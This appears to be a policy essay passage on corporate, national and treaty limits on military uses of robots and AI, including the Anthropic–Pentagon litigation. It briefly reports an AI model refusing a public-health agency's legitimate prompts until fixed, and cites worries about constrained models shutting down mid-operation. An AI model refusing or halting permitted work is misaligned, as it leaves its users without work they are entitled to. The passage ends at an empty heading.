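If companies gain by leaving out a safety rule, those that limit the military use of their products should feel pressure to drop the limits. Six robot makers, Google and the AI company Anthropic faced such pressure between 2022 and 2026, with mixed results. Most of their limits were promises or contract terms, which a company can drop without changing its product. But the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also led a court to consider limits that a maker builds into a product an army wants.

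### The robot makers' letter

In 2022 several people posted videos of guns strapped to robots that anyone could buy. That October, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree responded with an open letter, which Axios published in full in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) pointed out that some of the armed robots in the videos were made by the companies that signed the letter.

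The companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for them, and not to support anyone else who did. They gave an ethical reason and also a commercial one, which was that armed robots would make the public distrust a technology they hoped to sell as co-workers and household companions. The pledge cost little for a company with mostly civilian customers and may have helped sales, so it is weak evidence that companies would keep a limit that cost them a lot.

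The signatories wrote in the letter that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. This seems to mean only that they were not criticising weapons that governments already had, such as armed drones. The pledge itself makes no exception for armies, so a signatory would break it by helping an army mount a gun on one of the company's robot dogs. Ventresca (2022), in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, took the sentence to mean that the companies accepted weaponised robots in government hands, but the narrower reading fits the wording better.

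Ventresca reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, also objected that the pledge covers only one class of robot and leaves signatories free to work with armed forces in other ways. The campaign had also pointed out that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has a subsidiary that develops tanks and unmanned weapon systems. Boston Dynamics could therefore keep its pledge while its parent company armed other machines.

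The signatories left enforcement to themselves. They said they would review customers' plans "when possible", but the letter names no inspector and no penalty, and a review at the time of sale cannot bind somebody who later buys the robot second-hand. They also promised to explore technical features that might reduce the risk, but not to build them. Such features would have been the closest thing to a built-in rule, though they would have trouble detecting a gun with its own controls. The companies admitted that their commitment was not enough and asked governments to prohibit misuse.

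#### Ghost Robotics and Unitree

Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, did not sign. It sold mainly to armed forces and government agencies, and arms manufacturers had already fitted guns to its machines. Its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, told TechCrunch that the company would not "dictate to our government customers" what they did with the machines. It did restrict sales to the United States and allied governments. An American general who wanted an armed robot dog in 2022 could therefore turn to Ghost Robotics, even though the six companies refused to supply one.

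Unitree, the Chinese signatory, shows how little control a maker may have over its robots after selling them. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia. Observers thought it resembled a Unitree model, and Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military. Both could be right, because an army can buy a civilian robot through a dealer and add the rifle itself. In that case, Unitree would have kept its promise, but its robot would still have ended up in an armed unit.

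### Google and Anthropic rewrite their policies

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. The company remained open to other military work, such as cybersecurity.

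In February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. They also said that AI had become a general-purpose technology since Google wrote its first principles. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

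Google chose to drop its weapons pledge, with no public order from a government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an AI agreement worth up to $200 million, but the timing does not prove that Google changed its principles to get the agreement. Dropping the pledge also does not show that Google went on to build weapons. It does show that a company can drop a promise after seven years, and that the public and the employees who fought for the promise may have no way to enforce it.

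A year later Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, loosened a different kind of promise. Since 2023 its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets safeguards for increasingly capable models, had committed it to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

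Although this policy covers dangerous capabilities in general, not sales to armies, its new condition matters for any rule that rivals may ignore. There is a good argument for the condition, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But it also releases a company from its promise to pause when the race is close, which is when most of the game models predict the strongest pressure to cut safety. If every developer adopted the same condition, only the leader could ever be required to pause.

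### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic took a firmer position on weapons. The main source for what happened is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Like the robot maker in "Little Lost Robot", Anthropic had agreed to weaken its rules for a government customer, making this version less restrictive than the public one. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) quotes the company's complaint, which describes Claude Gov as less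 prone to refuse work on classified documents, military operations and threat analysis.

Anthropic's contract terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. During this period the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so officials did not at first see the two prohibitions as a danger.

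In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Lin noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the department would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

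Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

### Two rulings on one refusal

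On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. Section 3252, the law in her case, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that an American company that openly insisted on contract terms did not fit that description.

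She also doubted that officials believed their own warning. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Two days later, on 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, and *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her final order left it free to switch from Anthropic to another. A company can thus refuse an army's terms, but it may lose the army's business. In Lin's view, the government broke the law when it went further and told unrelated agencies and contractors to cut ties with Anthropic.

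In the second case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

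The 2018 law is broader than section 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

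Henderson thought that "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and required deliberate subversion or deception. Her reading seems more natural for a law about hostile interference. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk getting the label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would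 probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### When a built-in limit counts as a risk

The two courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic's limits were in the product. Lin found that the prohibitions on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were purely contractual. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down, so it had no technical means to enforce the prohibitions. The appeals majority stressed that Anthropic, by its own account, "encodes restrictions into Claude" that stop the model from doing certain tasks.

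Both descriptions can be true. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, but it relied on a contract for the two disputed limits and could train those limits into a future version. The company pointed out that a delivered model does not change and that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the Pentagon needs new versions and cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". On that reasoning, Anthropic's ability to build a limit into the next version was enough to make it a risk, even if the current version lacked it.

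The court record has one clear example of a trained limit getting in a government agency's way. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. The agency noticed this during normal use, and Anthropic worked with it and other suppliers to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. The incident supports both sides to some extent, because a built-in rule obstructed legitimate work but the problem was noticed and corrected.

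The ruling creates a problem for a company that wants to sell the US military a robot with a built-in rule against shooting people. If the company can update the rule, it has the kind of control that the majority treated as a risk. If nobody can update it, the army gets a robot whose rule it can never have changed. Being honest about the rule would not help, because the majority held that the maker's motive is irrelevant. Applying the ruling to robots is an inference, since the case was about language models, but the 2018 law covers information technology in general, which probably includes the software that controls a robot.

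The decision allows the Pentagon to keep such a robot out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but civilian customers can still legally buy it. A maker that wanted both markets would have a reason to produce two versions, as Anthropic did, or to save money by leaving the safety rule out of every robot. The second option is worse for safety, because a military purchasing requirement would then remove the safety rule from robots in warehouses and homes. No robot maker has yet publicly reported doing this because of the ruling.

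The ruling discourages makers only from choosing limits that the army does not share, so it poses no problem for rules the army wants, such as one against firing on American troops.

### Who should decide

The government's first argument is democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress makes the laws those forces must obey, while a technology company answers to its owners. After an earlier court victory in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. The Pentagon was also asking only for lawful uses, so on this view the law already protected the public, who did not need more protection from a supplier.

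The second part of the case is that a commander has to know before an operation that a system will do what he asks in battle. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny identifies the operation from the appeals opinion as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding and that it had no objection to that use. But the majority took the broader fear of unreliable systems seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

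Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, made a narrower version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over its lawful military uses. The Washington Examiner opinion article *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* compared Anthropic to an aircraft maker that sells the air force a fighter with a list of targets it may not bomb.

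Anthropic's main reply, which Amodei gave the Pentagon, was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. In an email on 15 January, he said the company had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He agreed that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

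He made a different argument about surveillance. AI makes it possible to monitor people on a scale that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws, so a use could be lawful and still be wrong. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The government is right that a company should not decide whether the United States has autonomous weapons. Whether a particular model is fit to control one is a separate question, and the maker may well know more about it than the buyer. The fighter comparison does not account for this distinction. An aircraft maker tells the air force how fast the plane can fly before its wings may fail, and nobody regards that warning as a veto over military policy.

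However, Anthropic's limit was stronger than a warning, because the contract would have prohibited the use even if the Pentagon had tested Claude and accepted the risk. The department tests new models before using them, so it could claim some expertise of its own. The surveillance limit is also harder to defend as engineering advice, because it rests largely on a view about rights. Courts and elected legislators are better placed to settle questions about rights, although they may take years to catch up with the technology.

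Both sides also relied on the difficulty of predicting and understanding AI models. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas described the model as "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box". They saw this as a reason the Pentagon might distrust Anthropic. But it is at least as good a reason not to let any supplier's model choose human targets. Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind.

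### What the refusal cost, and what it prevented

Anthropic kept its limits after the government threatened and then punished it, which counts against the claim that competition always forces companies to give way. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned public share sale. These estimates come from a party to a lawsuit, which had to show harm, but the company clearly did lose money when it lost Pentagon work and the contractors connected with it.

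Anthropic's losses were also limited in ways that make its example less general. The appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government, and according to spring 2026 news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA had started to use Mythos. Anthropic also had many other customers. A small robot company that depends on military research contracts, as Foundation does, might not survive refusing in the same way.

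The same company weakened its promise to pause in the week it refused the Pentagon's terms, perhaps because pausing could have lost it its place among the leading developers, while keeping the weapons limit risked only part of its business. Conviction may also matter. Amodei said that accepting the terms would go against his conscience, which the simple payoff tables leave out. But if a company will accept only limited losses for its principles, it is most likely to keep the limits that lose it the least, and limits on military sales are expensive.

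After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. According to Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, Elon Musk's company xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model with no restrictions. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within about a day of the designation. It publicly claimed three limits, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

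Lawfare found that the contract language OpenAI published was much weaker than this. The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the defence secretary can rewrite Department policy. The surveillance clause prohibits only "unconstrained" monitoring of private information, which may allow monitoring with slight constraints. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a rival that had just won his customer's business.

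Even so, OpenAI claimed the same limits that Anthropic had defended. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One company's refusal may therefore influence what its competitors feel able to say, and perhaps whom they can hire. Anthropic's refusal had much less effect on what the Pentagon could buy. The wording OpenAI accepted lets the Pentagon relax the rule on autonomous weapons by changing its own policy, as far as the law allows.

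## What each country requires of robots, and whom it exempts

The six robot makers that promised in 2022 not to arm their machines also asked governments to prohibit misuse. Unlike a promise, a law still binds a company when a rival pulls ahead. But each law covers only one territory, and the government that writes it can exempt its own army.

The table compares the rules of four large robot-making economies in late 2026.

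| | What a civilian robot must contain | Is arming one illegal? | Who is exempt | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Safety limits that operators cannot change in a dangerous way | No general ban, but firearms law controls the gun | Military and police machinery; AI solely for military, defence or national security use | National product-safety authorities |
| China | Safeguards in product standards, many of them voluntary | No general ban, but private guns are mostly illegal | The armed forces, which have separate standards | Market regulators; police for guns |
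| South Korea | Certified safety features in robots that use pavements; fences or equivalent safeguards in factories | No general ban, but gun law is strict | AI solely for defence or national security | Industry and labour ministries |
| United States | No general federal requirement | Yes for drones without federal permission; no federal equivalent for ground robots | The armed forces | Aviation and workplace-safety agencies |

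### The European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) comes closest to a legal requirement for a hardwired rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) says the EU intends it to deal with new risks from mobile robots and AI. It will replace a 2006 directive when it starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

Under the regulation, a maker assesses the dangers of its machine and sets the limits of its safety functions. Neither the operator nor the machine may then change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot with some autonomy must also keep to the task and space its maker defined. Most makers certify their own machines, but an outside body must check any safety function that relies on machine learning.

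These limits are built in so that the operator cannot change them, but the maker can. Anyone else who alters a robot enough to create a new hazard generally takes on the maker's legal duties. The regulation mostly covers accidents, such as crushing and collisions, so it makes a robot safer to work beside but does not give it a rule about whom it may attack.

The regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". According to a catalogue summary from iTeh Standards, it also excludes weapons covered by the EU's firearms directive. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it covers ordinary policing. A purpose-built police robot can therefore be exempt from the machinery rules while its AI is still subject to the AI Act.

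The machinery exemption covers only robots specially designed for war. The maker of a warehouse robot therefore has to meet the civilian requirements, even if an army later buys the standard model. That robot would still have an emergency stop and a force limit, at least until the army replaced the software.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed how the two laws fit together. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will move into the Machinery Regulation, so that in principle a maker needs one assessment instead of two. The change does not narrow the military exemption.

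### China and South Korea

Chinese and Korean documents contain broader rules, closer to Asimov's laws, but these have much less legal force. In July 2024 several Shanghai industry bodies published governance guidelines for humanoid robots, asking makers to ensure that their robots do not threaten human security, protect human dignity, and set up warning and emergency systems. No regulator can fine a company just for ignoring these guidelines.

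In early 2026 a Chinese national standards committee followed with a framework for humanoid robots, one of whose six parts covers safety and ethics. The framework is mainly a plan for standards not yet written. Chinese standards can be mandatory or recommended, and a manufacturer can generally ignore a recommended one unless a law or contract refers to it. China's Standardization Law leaves military standards to separate rules set by the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

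South Korea's 2008 law on intelligent robots provides for a robot ethics charter, which it defines as a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use robots. Journalists had compared an earlier draft of the charter to Asimov's laws, but the law does not require anyone to build a rule into a robot.

Korea's binding requirements are narrower. Since November 2023, delivery robots may use pavements if they pass a safety certification, open to robots of up to 500 kg that travel no faster than 15 km/h. In factories, employers must put a fence at least 1.8 metres high around an industrial robot unless it meets recognised safety standards. Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts AI that serves only defence or national security. This exemption matters in practice because a Korean company developed an armed sentry robot for the border with North Korea in the 2000s.

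In both countries, mounting a gun on a robot without permission is usually a crime under gun law. Gun law works well where guns are scarce, but it doesn't cover a robot that carries a home-made explosive or runs into people. Explosives and assault laws do, but they apply to the person responsible, usually after the fact.

Legislators, like engineers, seem to face a trade-off between rules that are easy to check and rules that cover what people fear from robots. A speed of 15 km/h is easy to put in a binding rule because an inspector can measure it. "Do not threaten human security" covers far more of those fears, but an inspector would have no clear test for it.

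### Civilian robots in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on what a robot must contain. The workplace-safety agency, OSHA, has no specific standard for robots and relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious hazards. Manufacturers mostly follow a voluntary national standard based on ISO 10218.

Since 2018, US federal law has prohibited anyone from flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without Federal Aviation Administration authorisation, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. No equivalent federal law covers a robot dog with a rifle on its back. State and local rules vary. North Dakota prohibited lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but did not prohibit less lethal ones. San Francisco's legislators voted in 2022 to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision about a week later.

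A bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023 would have banned making, selling or operating a robot or drone with a weapon mounted on it. Boston Dynamics, which is based in the state, supported it. The bill did not pass in the session that ended in 2024, and Massachusetts does not appear to have enacted such a ban since.

Even if it had passed, the bill would have exempted the US military and its defence contractors. A company like Foundation could have kept developing an armed humanoid under a Pentagon contract. The bill was better suited to restricting people who post videos of home-made armed robots, or a company that wanted to sell such machines to the public.

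### The American military's own rule

A military exempt from civilian rules may still have its own. The main U.S. rule is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Some of its other requirements amount to built-in rules. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Designers must include suitable protection against tampering, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These limits protect people only from attacks the commander did not intend.

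The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a commander can exercise human judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding when, where and why to use one that then chooses its own targets. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense).

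What the directive adds is a high-level review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. But some weapons are exempt:

- A robot dog with a rifle needs no such review if a person selects every target and it has no autonomous mode.
- A supervised gun that protects a staffed base by shooting down incoming missiles is exempt too, because it attacks objects and has to react quickly.
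- The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review of any other weapon in an "urgent military need", although under a recent law the department must notify Congress.

If someone later changes the robot dog's software so that it chooses its own targets, the review applies, but this depends on the army reporting the change. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed. The department now has to send Congress an annual report on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons, so legislators should know more than the public does.

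#### A human in the loop by choice

A Defense Department official told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the forces use autonomous capabilities. The phrase usually means that a person selects the targets. The forces may work this way, but the directive doesn't require it, since it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select targets without an operator.

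Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. One example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets. An operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. If only policy requires the operator's decision, an order can remove that requirement without any change to the drone.

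The boundary is also unclear in practice. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that a person has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent after a formation that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is uncertain whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the original group, or whether a person would have to select targets again.

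Software that recommends targets may never fire anything, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. NOTUS reports that the US military's use of AI came under scrutiny after American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran. Data that was reportedly outdated had labelled the school a military site. The report does not establish that AI caused the mistake, but it does show that human approval may not prevent a mistaken strike when the person approving it relies on a wrong label.

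### The revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum's general aim is to speed up the adoption of AI, partly by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, so it does not order the department to abandon safeguards.

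The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest one available to the public. The secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days. Such a notice may not be public, so the lack of a published text doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. He added that an enemy might manipulate a poorly tested weapon to make an ally withdraw permission for American bases. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by writing the human role into law.

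According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require a way for people to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and stop it. It would also require a fail-safe for manual control and records of how the weapon selected targets, and would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee still endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the defence department to "maximize uses" of the technology. If the draft becomes law, a defence secretary could no longer drop these features by rewriting a directive.

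Testing them would be harder, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had asked to cut by two-thirds. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found similar gaps between policy and staffing in a survey published in October. It surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

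The sample was only ten projects, some of them at an early stage, and the principles are advisory. But the officials were describing their own projects, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

#### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is setting up an organisation to buy and use such weapons faster. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command does not exist yet, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October.

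The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says the president can create the command himself, but its proposed budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support for such legislation is uncertain. The fallback in the memo that Vincent obtained is for the defence secretary to delegate powers he already holds.

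A single command could in principle make built-in limits more consistent, since one office would write requirements that several services now write separately. But the command's stated mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and the announcement does not give it the job of restraining them.

### How a rule gets lost between countries

The military exemptions weaken any common rule most directly. A robot can move into or out of an exemption without having to be changed, as Boardwalk's humanoid did under Foundation.

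A company can also move to avoid a law. If Massachusetts banned armed robots, a maker could set up a workshop in New Hampshire, an hour's drive from Boston. Moving to another country costs more, but a company could keep its engineers at home and assemble the weapon abroad. There is little evidence that robot makers have relocated for this reason, probably because so few laws restrict what they build.

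Parts and software cross borders more easily than companies do. China has banned the export of civilian drones for military purposes since 2023, yet both sides in Ukraine have used Chinese drones and components in large numbers. A motor has no military purpose until someone puts it in a weapon, and a dealer in a third country can resell it. People can download open-weight models directly, without going through a dealer.

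Export rules can still slow an army down and raise its costs. They do less to preserve a built-in safety rule, because most robot parts never contained one. A safety controller may contain a limit on force, but somebody who buys only the motors and cameras doesn't get that limit.

### How a large market spreads its rule

When countries' rules differ, a company may follow a large market's strict rule everywhere if making separate versions of a product is expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012, after the EU's influence on products elsewhere. She argued that it depends on a market too large to give up, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and a product that is hard to divide into regional versions.

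Phones show why the last condition matters. The EU required USB-C charging sockets on new phones from the end of 2024. Apple had already switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, since separate factory lines for Europe would have made little sense. In 2024, another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores. Apple kept its ban on them in the United States, which required only a difference in software.

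The same seems likely for robots. A padded arm, a weaker motor or a physical stop button will probably spread to other countries, because varying them by country means changing the factory. A no-go map or a rule in an AI model's prompt can depend on where the buyer lives. DJI, for example, dropped its no-fly zones in parts of Europe before it did in the United States, without having to build different drones. Unfortunately, some of the most meaningful rules are among the easiest to vary by country.

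Countries already share some robotics rules without a global mandate. Britain left the EU but still accepts the EU's safety mark on machinery. The American standard for industrial robots follows ISO's, and there are Asian versions too, so a factory arm has similar safeguards on three continents. This arrangement is closer to Schelling's lighthouse than to his whalers, because makers and employers both gain from it.

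A country can also spread a rule through its exports, as China could with humanoids. But the American import ban blocks that influence in one large market, and China's broadest safety principles are voluntary at home.

#### Whether it reaches military robots

The Brussels effect is weak for purpose-built weapons, because the EU exempts them from its civilian machinery rules and an army usually specifies what it wants and pays for a separate version. It is stronger when an army buys civilian machines. Trump's memorandum encourages agencies to adapt commercial technology, so some robots may arrive with civilian stop buttons and force limits. These features would make accidents less likely but would not stop a robot from carrying a gun.

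Military demand can also push in the opposite direction. The same memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the policy. The administration has requested $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily. A supplier that wants some of that money has a strong reason to design its product to meet the Pentagon's terms, even for civilian buyers.

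Some military limits may spread through arms sales. The American directive applies to a weapon's design, so a foreign army that buys the weapon would normally get its time limits, area limits and controls for switching it off, unless the maker produced an export version without them. A buyer would want those limits anyway. An army that wanted fewer restrictions could buy from another country.

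## The attempt to agree one rule for all states

An army can look abroad for a less restricted weapon only because countries have different rules. States have discussed a common rule since 2014. It would be much narrower than Asimov's, covering autonomous weapon systems but leaving armies free to kill enemy soldiers by other means.

### How one state can block a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its five protocols set the limits, and cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may refuse the rest. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would probably become a sixth protocol.

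The 128 member states decide by consensus instead of voting. A text passes if no state formally objects, so a state that dislikes it can let it pass by staying silent. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean campaigner's account of the talks, quotes Chile's delegate saying that consensus is not unanimity. But a single objection stops a text, even if the other 127 states accept it. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to block treaty negotiations.

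The consensus rule also helps to keep the states with the strongest armies in the CCW. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong, probably in part because the other members cannot outvote them.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention as a possible way around the veto. Article 8 lets a majority of members, 65 states, call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. By September 2026, 70 members supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself. States adopted the convention by consensus, so Russia could argue that it would have a veto there too.

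### What the expert group agreed in September

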